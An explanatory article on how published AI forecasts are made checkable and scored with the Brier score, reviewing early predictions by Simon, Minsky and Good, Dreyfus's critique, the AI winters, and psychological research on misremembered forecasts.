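# The track record of published AI predictions and why failed forecasts are passed over

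## What a checkable forecast is and how it is scored

Researchers, company heads, futurists and critics have published forecasts about artificial intelligence since around the time the field was named. Herbert Simon, one of its founders, predicted in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Some forecasts concern a single task, such as winning at chess or proving a theorem. Others concern how many people will use AI or lose work to it. The most quoted ones give a year for human-level AI, a general term for AI that matches people across most tasks.

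Early forecasts of general machine intelligence predicted it far too soon, while most forecasts of AI capabilities that came due in 2025 and 2026 underestimated the pace of progress. Writers constantly quote a few famous misses, but nobody ever checked many of the lesser-known ones, so the common complaint that everyone forgets the failures is only partly true. Judging this record requires a way to tell whether a forecast came true and a way to score people who gave odds instead of a flat yes or no.

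### The parts of a forecast

A checkable forecast has four parts: an event, a date, a probability, and resolution criteria, which are the rules for deciding whether the event happened. That decision is called resolution.

"AI will soon do most office work" is not a checkable forecast. "Most" could refer to tasks, hours or jobs, and it is unclear whether work still counts as done by AI when a person checks it. "Soon" could mean two years or twenty, and "will" could express 55% confidence or 99%. The sentence also specifies no statistic or judge to settle the outcome, so ten years later a believer and a sceptic could look at the same offices and each claim to have been right.

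Real forecasts often have only some of the parts. In February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that most tasks of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing people would be "fully automated by an AI within the next 12 to 18 months", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*. That forecast gives a rough event and a date, between February and August 2027, but no probability and no test for "fully automated". *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that by June Suleyman was saying AI would take over mundane tasks and would not take white-collar jobs within 18 months. Its headline called this backtracking. It may have been, but the February statement was about tasks and the June one was largely about jobs, so Suleyman could maintain that the two agree, and the wording is too loose to prove otherwise.

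Older forecasts have the same problem. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked at long-range forecasts from the 1960s onward for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. One from 1980 put the world's population in 2000 at 6.35 billion, which anyone can check. One from 1964 expected automation to advance by 2000 to "sophisticated, high-IQ machines", but it is unclear whether a chess program would count, or a program that does well only on IQ tests. A vague forecast can still be judged false if every reasonable reading of it is false. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check. One from 1967 predicted the number of Americans aged 14 and over in 2000, but the available sources disagreed, and one of them counted only from age 15.

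A missing probability is as serious a problem as a missing definition. Muehlhauser points out that a forecaster who is right half the time has done well if the forecasts carried 50% confidence and badly if they carried 90%. Without the stated confidence, nobody can tell which. In predictions of when human-level AI will arrive, this ambiguity can shift the date by years. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) notes that one person "predicts" the year by which human-level AI is more likely than not, and another the year by which it is almost certain.

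Forecasting platforms have rules to make questions checkable. Metaculus, a website where the public submits and answers forecasting questions, tells writers in its *Question writing and submission guidelines* to define their terms, name an authoritative source, settle edge cases and say what happens if the source stops publishing. Writers may not resolve their own questions. Metaculus also uses a test from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitely whether the event occurred. "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" fails because someone who saw everything the AI ever did would still not know which goals to count. Metaculus suggests replacing such a question with several narrower ones, which works but may lose some of what made people curious.

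People can word a forecast badly even when they have money at stake. Rethink Priorities' *Types of specification problems in forecasting* describes a 2016 bet on whether restaurants would regularly sell cultured meat for under $100. Near the end of 2021, it was unclear what "regularly", "sell" and "restaurant" meant, and the bet went to an arbiter.

Strict criteria bring a different problem, which is that the event and its resolution can come apart. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a project of the Forecasting Research Institute, collects forecasts from more than 300 specialists. One of its questions is whether AI will solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem, one of seven famous problems in mathematics that each carried a $1 million prize, by 2027, 2030 or 2040. A problem counts as solved only when the Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers the prizes, accepts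 the solution. Its rules, as MathWorld summarizes them, require publication in a qualifying outlet, general acceptance among mathematicians, and a wait of at least two years after publication. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains how that waiting period led to a forecast of 2% for 2027. (A superforecaster is a person chosen for top accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, mostly on geopolitics.)

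On November 20, 2026 the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a formally verified proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the seven problems, found with Anthropic's AI, Claude. Two weeks later the Clay Mathematics Institute's *Millennium Prize Problems Update* (2026) hailed the announcement and defended the "unhurried nature" of the prize evaluation. No proof announced in 2026 can meet the two-year rule before 2028, so Mayland's 2% will almost certainly earn a near-perfect score, even though AI had already helped to produce the proof by the year in question. Mayland gave a good answer to the question as written, but a reader who took the 2% for a view about AI and mathematics would have been badly misled. A similar question, Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024), requires the AI to operate independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median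 answer in June 2026, from only 17 forecasters, was December 2035. The Riemann proof may not count there, since Alpöge guided the early part of the work.

### The Brier score, calibration and baselines

Once a set of forecasts has resolved, the usual grade is the Brier score. Glenn Brier, a meteorologist at the US Weather Bureau, devised it because forecasters who knew how they would be graded had a reason to shade their forecasts to suit the grading. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed to square the gap between the stated probability and what happened. In the form now standard, which *AIA Forecaster* (2025) sets out, an event that happens counts as 1 and one that does not counts as 0, and the score is the average squared gap:

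Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (probability − outcome)²

Three forecasts are enough to show the working.

| Probability given | Outcome | Gap | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | yes (1) | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 60% | no (0) | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| 20% | no (0) | 0.2 | 0.04 |

The squared gaps add up to 0.41, and dividing by three gives a score of 0.137. Nearly all of the 0.41 comes from the 60% forecast, because squaring gives large gaps much more weight than small ones. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, a forecaster who is certain and wrong every time scores 1, and someone who says 50% to everything scores 0.25. Brier's original formula counts "rain" and "no rain" separately, so the scores in the 1950 paper are twice as large.

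Squaring the error also rewards forecasters for announcing the probability they believe. If a forecaster believes an event has probability q and announces p, the expected score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to q(1 − q) + (p − q)². Lower scores are better, and the announcement affects only the second term, which is smallest when p equals q. Brier wrote that a forecaster who deals only in zeros and ones without the skill to justify them "is fooling nobody but himself". For example, a forecaster who believes an event is 70% likely has an expected score of 0.21 if they announce 70% and 0.30 if they announce 100%.

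A forecaster can have a good Brier score and still be poorly calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities don't match how often the events happen. When a calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Somebody who says 95% about events that happen 80% of the time averages a Brier score of about 0.18, which is better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%, but the events fail to happen four times as often as the forecasts imply. *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (2026), a study of AI forecasters, measures calibration separately by sorting forecasts into ten probability bands and comparing each band with its rate of yes outcomes.

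Calibration can only be measured over many forecasts. If a forecaster gives an event a 70% chance, neither outcome proves the forecast wrong. This makes calibration hard to measure for AI forecasts, because large sets of resolved questions are scarce. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that a large 2022 tournament gave its organizers just 38 near-term questions to score by mid-2025, though it had 169 participants and also covered climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. Forecasts can also be well calibrated but uninformative. As Muehlhauser observes, anyone can be perfectly calibrated by giving a fair coin a 50% chance of heads.

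A forecaster's score should be compared with a baseline, the score of a simple rule that the forecaster ought to beat. In an example from Brier's paper, it rained on three of ten occasions. Someone with no skill at telling one day from another could have done no better than to say 30% every time, which scores 0.21 on today's scale. The actual forecasts beat that, scoring about 0.095. Saying 50% every time scores 0.25, which is easier to beat, so beating it is weaker evidence of skill.

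The natural baselines for AI forecasts are "no change" and "the trend continues". The panel also forecast what share of US ride-hailing trips driverless cars would provide in 2027 and 2030. The share was 0.27% in the last quarter of 2024. Doubling it every year gives 2.2% for 2027 and 17.3% for 2030, which are exactly Mayland's median forecasts. The median expert forecast for 2027 was 7.3%. Once the 2027 figure is available, we can check whether the experts' knowledge of AI made their forecast more accurate than the doubling rule.

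Baselines also guard against unfair comparisons between people who answered questions of different difficulty. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) gives the example of lead time: an outcome can be uncertain a week ahead but nearly certain a few hours before, so a late forecaster can score better with less skill. Average scores can also hide skill at predicting rare events. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) gives an example with 50 questions that are coin flips and 50 about events with a 5% chance. A forecaster who states those base rates averages about 0.149. One who predicts the rare-event questions perfectly and gives 50% for each coin flip improves only to 0.125. Many of the AI questions people care most about concern events that looked improbable beforehand, and an average Brier score gives little credit for predicting them.

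### Capability, adoption and human-level AI

AI forecasts have three kinds of target, which are easily confused. A capability forecast is about what a system can do, such as reach a given score on a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) or complete a particular piece of work. An adoption forecast is about use, revenue or jobs. For example, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) expected AI to assist with 18% of US work hours by 2030, about four times the level when the panel reported. A forecast of human-level AI is about the breadth of a system's abilities, and it depends heavily on what the forecaster thinks "human-level" means.

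Someone can be right about one target and wrong about another. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), describes a researcher who expects human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on the labor market until 2045. Both could be correct. The report cites research on American factories, where productivity gains from electricity trailed its adoption by two to four decades. It warns against assuming the same lag for software, since ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months. Suleyman's forecast combines two targets. The first, human-level performance on professional tasks, is a claim about what AI can do, and it could come true without the second, full automation of tasks, which also requires employers to change how they work.

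Forecasts of human-level AI are the hardest to pin down. AI Impacts describes two researchers who were asked about AI "roughly as good as humans". Pei Wang took it to mean a machine that processes information on roughly the same principles as people, whatever its behavior. Nils Nilsson preferred to ask when AI could do about 80% of human jobs as well as people do. The two definitions could be met decades apart. Wording matters in surveys too. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date for an even chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, while for "full automation of labor" it was 2116, though many readers would take the two phrases to describe the same world.

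### How forecasts come to be passed over

A forecast can escape any consequence in three ways, and the causes differ.

Often nobody checks whether a forecast came true. Muehlhauser found that even the most prominent long-range forecasting studies had apparently never been checked for accuracy, either by the people who ran them or by their funders. This can happen for innocent reasons. The wording may be too loose to check, the data may not exist, or the project may have ended. Checking a twenty-year-old forecast is also dull work that few people are paid to do.

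Other forecasts are checked and excused. The forecaster or a sympathetic reader argues that the forecast was nearly right, or right in substance and wrong only on timing. Loose wording makes this easier, but precise wording does not prevent it. Some excuses are sound, so each needs weighing. For example, someone who gave high odds to an AI-assisted Millennium Prize solution by 2027 will probably lose on the panel's criteria, but will have a good case that they understood the situation better than the winners did. It is a warning sign when a forecaster cites the fine print only after misses.

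The remaining possibility is that everyone accepts the forecast was wrong and the forecaster keeps the same audience anyway. The explanation then has to be that the audience wanted something from the forecaster besides accuracy. Better question-writing would allow many more forecasts to be checked and leave less room for excuses, but it would not change an audience that knows the forecast was wrong and does not mind.

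The same standards apply to predictions that expect too little of AI. A confident statement that AI will not do something by a given date is also a forecast, and it fails if AI does it by then, though "failed AI prediction" tends to call to mind a machine that never arrived. The Brier score treats both mistakes equally, with a penalty of 0.9025 for assigning 95% to an event that does not happen or 5% to one that does.

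## The first forecasts and what became of them, 1957 to 1992

Herbert Simon made the chess forecast on November 14, 1957, in a banquet speech to the Operations Research Society of America in Pittsburgh. Allen Newell, a colleague at the Carnegie Institute of Technology, had worked on the text, and the two published it as *Heuristic Problem Solving* in 1958. They had some reason for confidence. A year before the speech, they and the programmer Cliff Shaw had completed the Logic Theorist, a program that proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of *Principia Mathematica*, Alfred North Whitehead and Bertrand Russell's attempt to derive mathematics from logic.

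Simon told the guests that the world now had machines "that think, that learn, and that create". He said that in "a visible future" these machines would handle as wide a range of problems as the human mind does. Nobody can score that forecast, because it gives no deadline. Writers have copied the passage faithfully. The version that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus gave in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965) differs by only a couple of words from the one in Conversable Economist (2020), an economics blog.

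### Four forecasts for 1967

Simon did set a deadline of ten years for the forecasts that followed. He said a digital computer would be world chess champion unless the rules barred it. A computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem, and one would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of statements about what such programs are like. Simon gave no probability for any of these forecasts.

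The chess forecast is the easiest to judge. In 1956 a group at Los Alamos had written a program that played poor but legal chess on a six-by-six board. Newell, Shaw and Simon's own program lost its last official game, in October 1960, to a ten-year-old novice, according to Dreyfus. By 1967 MIT's Mac Hack VI had become the first program to beat a person in a tournament game, but it was far below championship level. IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, thirty years after Simon's deadline.

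Some people had doubted the date from the start. A chess expert quoted on Chess Programming Wiki's *Herbert Simon* page remembers laughing at it "because I knew too much about chess", though the expert dates the speech to 1956. A Russian researcher whom Dreyfus cites thought ten years was a conservative estimate.

The theorem forecast failed too. The Logic Theorist had found a shorter proof of one theorem in *Principia*, but the theorem was already known. In 1960 Herbert Gelernter, whose program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote that hardly any expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory in three years. Dreyfus called this the first AI prediction with a short enough deadline to have been discredited already. Two years before Simon's deadline, Dreyfus judged that the field was still far from an important new theorem.

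Nobody seems to have tested the music forecast. Simon did not name any critics or define "considerable", so one friendly review might be enough to fulfill it, or it might take a broad consensus. Dreyfus examined the chess and theorem forecasts closely but did not survey music.

Simon and Newell could help make the psychology forecast come true. According to the National Academy of Sciences' biographical memoir *Allen Newell* (2024), Newell worked steadily from the autumn of 1955 to make computer simulation the main tool for understanding the mind. He continued this work through his 1990 book *Unified Theories of Cognition*. The approach became influential, but by 1967 it had not come close to covering most of psychology. At a 1984 panel, printed as *The Dark Ages of AI* by McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985), the researcher B. Chandrasekaran still said that the idea of thinking as computation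 was going to matter to the psychology of the next generation.

Early difficulties did not make the forecasters more cautious. In 1958, while their own chess program still had bugs, Newell, Shaw and Simon repeated the theorem and music forecasts and added that "only moderate extrapolation" from existing programs would supply the necessary problem-solving power.

### Minsky's generation and Good's moving dates

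In a study for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original texts of many early forecasts to read them in context. Two come from Marvin Minsky, another of the field's founders. In 1961 Minsky said that machines "may surpass us in general intelligence" within "our lifetime". He was 33 then and died in 2016, so the period is over, but "may" is so weak that someone who thought the chance was one in five could have used the same sentence.

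In 1967 Minsky made a firmer forecast. He was "convinced" that "within a generation" few compartments of intellect would lie outside the machine's realm, and the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". If a generation is 25 to 30 years, the forecast came due between 1992 and 1997. Machines still could not do most of what people do with their minds in those years, so the forecast is false on every reasonable reading, even though "few compartments" and "substantially" are vague.

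The British mathematician and cryptologist I. J. Good published at least four forecasts of when an AI capability would exist. They are a good early example of re-dating, which means replacing a date that has passed or looks wrong with a new one.

| Year | What Good expected | When |
|---|---|---|
| 1959 | "A really useful artificial brain" | In 20 years, multiplied or divided by 1½ (1972 to 1989) |
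| 1962 | A machine that sets off explosive growth in science | 1978 |
| 1965 | An "ultraintelligent" machine, far better than any person at every intellectual activity | "More probable than not" by the end of the century |
| 1970 | An ultraintelligent machine | About 1994, give or take 10 years |

Part of the shift may come from the events being somewhat different, since a useful artificial brain is a less demanding goal than a machine that far surpasses everyone. Still, Good expected the first to lead quickly to the second, and the central date moved 16 years later in the eight years between 1962 and 1970. None of the predictions came true on time, and the latest date, the end of the 1970 range, passed in 2004.

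Good's re-dating looks more like ordinary updating than a way to avoid ever being wrong, though re-dating can be used for that. Good moved the date before the old one had passed, as a forecaster should when progress disappoints. Each older forecast still counts as a miss at its own date.

Good also told readers more than Simon or Minsky did. His 1962 statement included a cost of $10 to the power 8.7 ± 1.0, or about $50 million to $5 billion. His 1965 statement gave a rough probability, and the Brier score penalizes a miss at "more probable than not" much less than one at Minsky's "I am convinced". In 1959 he put the chance that people would develop the artificial brain within a hundred years at better than even, and that forecast is still open because the period runs to 2059.

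### Two famous quotations

Simon made the most repeated early forecast in 1960, when he wrote that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser found the sentence in a passage about which jobs people would have in 1980. Simon based his answer on comparative advantage, the economic principle that each party should do the work at which it is *relatively* best, even if the other party is better at everything. He thought people would keep jobs that need flexible handling of rough surroundings, such as operating earth-moving equipment, as well as some kinds of unstructured problem solving and services that depend on meeting face to face. Muehlhauser concludes that Simon may not have meant anything like human-level AI.

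The list of jobs gives that reading some support. If Simon thought machines would be able to do anything a person can, it is a little odd that he singled out rough ground as a place where they would struggle. But the context probably excuses the forecast less than Muehlhauser suggests. Simon wrote "technologically" before the claim about any work and "economically" before the claim about which jobs people would keep. An economist who believed that machines could do every job would need comparative advantage to explain why people still had jobs. If Simon meant this, he made a capability forecast, which had plainly failed by 1980, and a much milder adoption forecast, that people would be "somewhat less involved" in day-to-day work. The usual quotation leaves out the adoption forecast, so Simon seems to predict that people would have no work left.

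The other famous quotation may be an invention. In November 1970 *Life* magazine ran an article by Brad Darrach about Shakey, a robot at the Stanford Research Institute. Darrach reported Minsky as saying that a machine with "the general intelligence of an average human being" would exist in three to eight years. It would read Shakespeare, grease a car and play office politics, and would reach genius level within months of starting to educate itself.

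Minsky wrote a rebuttal when the article appeared, according to two histories of the field that Muehlhauser consulted, by Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier, and in an interview published in 1997 he called the quotation "made up". Bertram Raphael, who spent a lot of time with Darrach for the article, told McCorduck that many of the direct quotations were imaginary or badly out of context. Raphael also said that Darrach described seeing the robot hurry from office to office, although the team had never demonstrated anything to him because they were changing computer systems. The article misspells the robot's name and calls Alan Turing "Ronald". Darrach also wrote that the robot could travel about the moon for months on its own, but according to Crevier it could barely manage a straight corridor.

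Some evidence supports Darrach. The denials come from Minsky, who had the most to lose, and Muehlhauser could not say whether a copy of the rebuttal survives. Minsky later claimed to have shared the view of the AI pioneer John McCarthy, who joked that an intelligent machine might take anywhere from four to four hundred years, but the earliest record Muehlhauser found of Minsky endorsing that line is from 1981. McCarthy held that view by April 1972, when he wrote to a colleague that the goal might be five hundred years off or only five, but his letter is weak evidence of what Minsky believed in 1970. Minsky had also been publicly optimistic for a decade.

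On balance, the quotation is too doubtful to count against Minsky. Three to eight years is also far shorter than the "generation" he had predicted in print three years earlier. Excluding the quotation does little for his record, though, because the 1967 forecast, which he published himself, failed.

### What other researchers expected

Simon, Minsky and Good were unusual in naming dates. Muehlhauser found that the great majority of early AI publications contain nothing about how soon human-level AI might arrive, and researchers who expected slow progress may have felt less need to write about it. Because of this selection effect, the surviving forecasts are not typical of what people believed.

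Some respected people were openly cautious. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, expected "remarkable advances" in some kinds of programming within ten or twenty years. But in 1963 he said the day when machines might outsmart people was "a long way in the future", if it came at all. At a panel in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to win over John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs. Minsky offered to bet that the IBM 704, a computer millions of times slower than a 2015 smartphone, could eventually read handwriting faster than a person. Pierce said such bets were nice and asked, "how long do we have to wait?"

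A 1972 survey gives a better idea of the typical view. In *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (1973), Donald Michie, who led machine intelligence research at Edinburgh, reported a poll of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field. One question was how many years it would take to build a computing system with intelligence at the adult human level. Michie printed the answers only as a graph, but the counts appear in Stuart's *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions*, a short post on behalf of the researcher Kaj Sotala.

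| Years until adult human-level AI | Date implied | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1977 | 0 |
| 10 | 1982 | 1 |
| 20 | 1992 | 16 |
| 50 | 2022 | 20 |
| More than 50 | After 2022 | 26 |

These add up to 63, four short of the number polled. The most likely explanation is that four people skipped the question. Michie introduces the result of another question, about the risk that machines might take over human affairs, with the words "of those replying", which suggests that people could leave blanks. No source confirms this, and AI Impacts' *Michie Survey* notes that it is unclear whether Michie ran the poll.

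The median answer was 50 years. Grace (2015), in *Michie and overoptimism*, observes that this is further off than the median in almost all later surveys up to that time, which mostly fell between 30 and 40 years. The options were coarse, so somebody who thought 35 years might have chosen 50. Grace also notes that almost three quarters of the respondents had not been proved wrong by 2015. But 2022 passed without a machine that matched adults in all areas, so 37 of the 63 were too optimistic. The other 26 were right, but they had answered "more than 50", which is easy to get right because it has no upper limit.

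The famous forecasters look extreme next to these figures. Simon's date for machines that could do any work was 1980, whereas only one respondent in 1972 expected human-level AI within ten years. Good's date of 1994 was closer to ordinary opinion, but it fits best with the answer of the 17 respondents (27%) who expected human-level AI within twenty years. The survey responses also greatly outnumber the individual forecasts. Grace counted only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the dataset of timeline forecasts that researchers assembled decades later.

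Fame is only part of the explanation. Most of the bold forecasts date from 1957 to 1967, and the survey's respondents had seen several more years of disappointing results. Early optimism may have been fairly common among the leaders. According to the roboticist Hans Moravec, McCarthy hoped when he started Stanford's AI project in 1963 that it would produce a machine with full intelligence within ten years, an aim that Moravec thought had seemed plausible at the time. By 1972 McCarthy's own estimate ranged up to five hundred years, and at a conference in 2006 he admitted that AI had turned out to be "harder than we thought". The survey can show that the best-known predictions did not represent the field in 1972, but it is much weaker evidence of what the field believed in 1957. Respondents were also not asked how confident they were.

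### Dreyfus against the field

Dreyfus attacked the forecasts before they came due. According to Brey (2001), the RAND Corporation, a research organization where Newell and Simon headed an AI program, recruited Dreyfus as a consultant to evaluate their work. His connection to RAND was his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there.

The resulting report describes a quick success followed by a stall in game playing, problem solving, translation and pattern recognition alike. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million over ten years on machine translation, which Dreyfus considered the field's most unequivocal failure. Even the Logic Theorist looked less impressive by 1965, because a program by the logician Hao Wang had proved all 52 of the *Principia* theorems in under five minutes without the human-style rules of thumb that Newell and Simon thought essential.

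Dreyfus blamed programmers' attempts to break thinking down into explicit rules that operate on separate facts. He argued that people also do things that are hard to reduce to such rules. They sense which part of a chessboard matters without checking every possibility, tell essential facts from incidental ones, and work with words whose meaning is not fully settled.

Dreyfus's clearest example was chess. A program has to judge whether a piece is in danger. That depends on what defends the piece, who is ahead, who is attacking and whether a forced checkmate is near, and some of those things depend on which pieces are in danger. A human player defines danger only as precisely as the next move requires. Dreyfus argued that a computer must either use a crude definition and play badly, or follow up every consequence and get stuck in a loop. He concluded from arguments like this that computers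 could manage simple association and small formal systems such as checkers. He thought they would make only a little progress with chess or advanced mathematics, and none with ordinary language, riddles or distorted patterns.

That forecast was a better guide than Simon's for the next decade or so. In 1966 a US advisory committee reported that no machine had translated general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of it, and the government cancelled its funding for translation research. Muehlhauser had expected little from a philosopher who wrote his dissertation on Heidegger, but after reading the philosopher's report, he judged its criticisms of 1960s methods largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons.

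However, Dreyfus's criticism went beyond the methods of the 1960s. According to the report's summary, significant progress on chess and language must wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", with the human brain as the only existing prototype. This was wrong, since Deep Blue was a digital computer, as are the machines that now translate and hold conversations. Muehlhauser partly defends Dreyfus on the grounds that he used "digital computer" loosely and often meant one programmed with the rule-based techniques of the day. The defense has some merit, because Dreyfus quoted with approval Shannon's guess that better machines would not give each component a simple, easily described function, which is a fair description of the neural networks behind today's AI. But those networks run on digital hardware, and Dreyfus also wrote that "the boundary is near", a forecast that has held up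 no better than Simon's date for chess.

Newell and Simon vigorously criticized Dreyfus's report, as Brey records, and Seymour Papert of MIT answered it at length in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968), which points out several errors. Dreyfus had accused Simon of implying in a 1962 article that the chess forecast was almost fulfilled. Papert replied that the article was about rules for human players to follow, and that four months later Newell, Shaw and Simon had called their programs' play mediocre in a paper that Dreyfus himself quoted. A chess program had also beaten Dreyfus while the report was in press.

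Papert's best objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all possible digital computers from the "puny machines" of the first decade, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do.

Dreyfus had hoped that researchers would meet in November 1967 to compare Simon's forecasts with the results. Papert dated his memo January 1968, two months after the ten years ran out. In the chapter defending Simon, Papert mentions the chess forecast and Simon's "original optimism", and argues in detail about whether Dreyfus quoted people fairly, but never mentions that the forecast had just failed. Muehlhauser complains that AI researchers hardly responded to Dreyfus and often misrepresented his claims when they did. The first complaint is a little harsh given Papert's memo, though Papert marked it as a draft and not for distribution.

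### From general intelligence to expert systems

The missed dates did no visible harm to Simon and Newell's careers. In 1975 they shared the Turing Award, the highest honor in computer science, for research that was still important regardless of the forecasts. Funders treated the field as a whole more harshly.

Britain's Science Research Council was receiving more and more applications for AI grants, so it asked James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for work on fluid flow, to survey the field. His survey, *Artificial Intelligence* (Lighthill, 1972), devoted a chapter to "Past Disappointments". The council printed it the next year with comments from four scientists, including Michie, as Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues' *Lighthill Report* (1973). This was one of the few occasions when an official body set out to compare the field's promises with its results and let researchers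 answer. According to a standard history that Muehlhauser quotes, the report was the basis for the British government's decision to end support for AI research at all but two universities. The consequences of failure fell on British laboratories, although the boldest promises had come mostly from Americans.

Accounts of American funding conflict. Some histories date the first "AI winter", a period of scarce money and low expectations, from about 1973, when DARPA, the US military's research agency, cut its AI spending. But the AI researcher Nils Nilsson remembered roughly 1975 to 1985 as boom years. There is more agreement that by the early or mid-1970s most researchers had realized how hard general intelligence would be, and that many turned to a narrower goal.

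That goal was the expert system, a program that stores what specialists know about one subject and applies it to new cases. Michie reported in the article with the survey that an early example, DENDRAL, already outperformed postdoctoral chemists at identifying certain classes of organic compound. Another system, R1, helped the Digital Equipment Corporation configure orders for new computers and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. By 1988 DuPont had 100 expert systems in use and 500 in development. Over the 1980s the AI industry grew from a few million dollars to billions.

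In 1981 Japan announced the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year plan to build intelligent computers. American companies responded by forming a research consortium, and Britain restored the funding it had cut after the Lighthill report. DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative, whose aims included self-driving vehicles.

### The warning of 1984

In 1984, when funding for AI was growing fast, the American Association for Artificial Intelligence held a panel on whether the boom would end badly. Its chair, Drew McDermott of Yale, described a worst case for the next five years. The Strategic Computing program would collapse as its autonomous vehicles failed to move, the Fifth Generation project would produce nothing useful, every startup would fail, and researchers would hurriedly rename their projects. McDermott said some people were calling this an "AI Winter", but did not think that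 it, or even a milder version, was likely.

The other speakers in McDermott and colleagues disagreed about who would do the damage. Roger Schank, also of Yale, dismissed the press and the public as irrelevant and worried about large companies. He said they had set up AI groups with people who had often done no more than read a book on the subject, and when those groups disappointed, the companies' presidents would complain directly to the top of the Defense Department. John McDermott of Carnegie-Mellon, drawing on his experience with R1, doubted that disappointed customers would leave. He thought people who got something useful, even if it was less than they had hoped for, would become better informed. Ron Ohlander of DARPA expected failures and a shakeout among companies, but thought the government would maintain and probably increase its funding.

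These were forecasts too, and the gloomier ones were more accurate. *AI winter*, a reference article, lists the collapse of the market for Lisp machines (computers specialized for AI programming) in 1987, the end of new AI spending by Strategic Computing in 1988, and the "quiet disappearance" of the Fifth Generation's original goals in the 1990s. These events were milder than McDermott's worst case but worse than he thought likely. Government funding bore out Ohlander's optimism for about four years. These dates cannot settle John McDermott's point, since funding can fall for reasons other than disappointment.

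Muehlhauser takes the panel as evidence that researchers had not forgotten the 1960s. He writes that the failure of the early forecasts "was no secret, and stuck with the field thereafter". A good deal of evidence supports this. The dataset of timeline forecasts has only three individual predictions of human-level AI published between 1971 and 1992, and all three extrapolate from computer power and have little to do with expert systems. In 1982 Patrick Winston of MIT told *Fortune* that researchers were "being whipsawed by our history" and feared that romantic expectations would again lead to disappointment. The article opened with talk of a possible breakthrough, but most of the rest was about how hard it was to get simple programs to work.

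Comments from the same panel, however, suggest that researchers kept making big promises in speech after they stopped putting dates in print. Schank recalled telling a colleague, Eugene Charniak, in about 1974 that within ten years he could do what he had promised. "It's been ten years. I haven't done them", Schank told the audience, adding that fifty years might not be enough. Chandrasekaran remembered AI people saying only five years before the panel that they would clone the human mind. These are two speakers' recollections, but they suggest that Muehlhauser's search of published forecasts makes the field look more cautious than it was.

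Whether people remembered the earlier forecasts also depended on how long they had been in the field. McDermott saw unease among researchers with more than about four years' experience, but the boom had brought in many people with less. Most of the new money also went to a different promise. Someone who knew about Simon's chess forecast could still reasonably invest in a program that configured computer orders, and R1 shows that such an investment could pay. The trouble came when buyers confused the new promise with the old one. Schank described a real estate developer who wanted to build an industrial park for expert-systems companies and believed that such programs held everything a person knows. When Schank objected that nobody could do that yet, the developer replied, "No, but that's what expert systems are."

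## Research since 1975 on why wrong forecasts cost their authors little

In 1984 Roger Schank quoted a ten-year promise to an audience and admitted he had kept none of it. Few forecasters do this, and research on memory suggests that many would misremember their own predictions if they tried. Psychologists have studied how people remember their forecasts and excuse the ones that fail, and economists have studied what forecasters can gain by exaggerating. Almost all of this evidence comes from politics and economics, so applying it to AI is an inference.

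### Misremembered predictions

In February 1972, just before President Richard Nixon flew to China, two psychologists at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem asked students in Israel to estimate the chances of fifteen possible outcomes, including that Nixon would meet Mao Zedong at least once and that the United States would set up a permanent diplomatic mission in Peking (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974, *I Knew It Would Happen*). The psychologists repeated the exercise for Nixon's visit to the Soviet Union that May. Two weeks later for some groups, and months later for others, they unexpectedly asked the students to write down their original estimates from memory. Students who had forgotten a number were to give the one they would have given before the trip. The students then marked which events they believed had happened.

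About three quarters of the students tended to remember giving higher probabilities than they really had to events they thought had happened. The share was 67% after two weeks and 84% after three to six months, a difference on the edge of statistical significance. Fischhoff and Beyth fitted lines to the answers. On these lines, students who had originally given an event a 20% chance typically remembered giving it about 61% if they thought it had happened and about 20% otherwise, though some points on the lines rest on five answers or fewer. By the students' own account, one in ten of the events they had originally called impossible took place, but they remembered hardly anything surprising happening.

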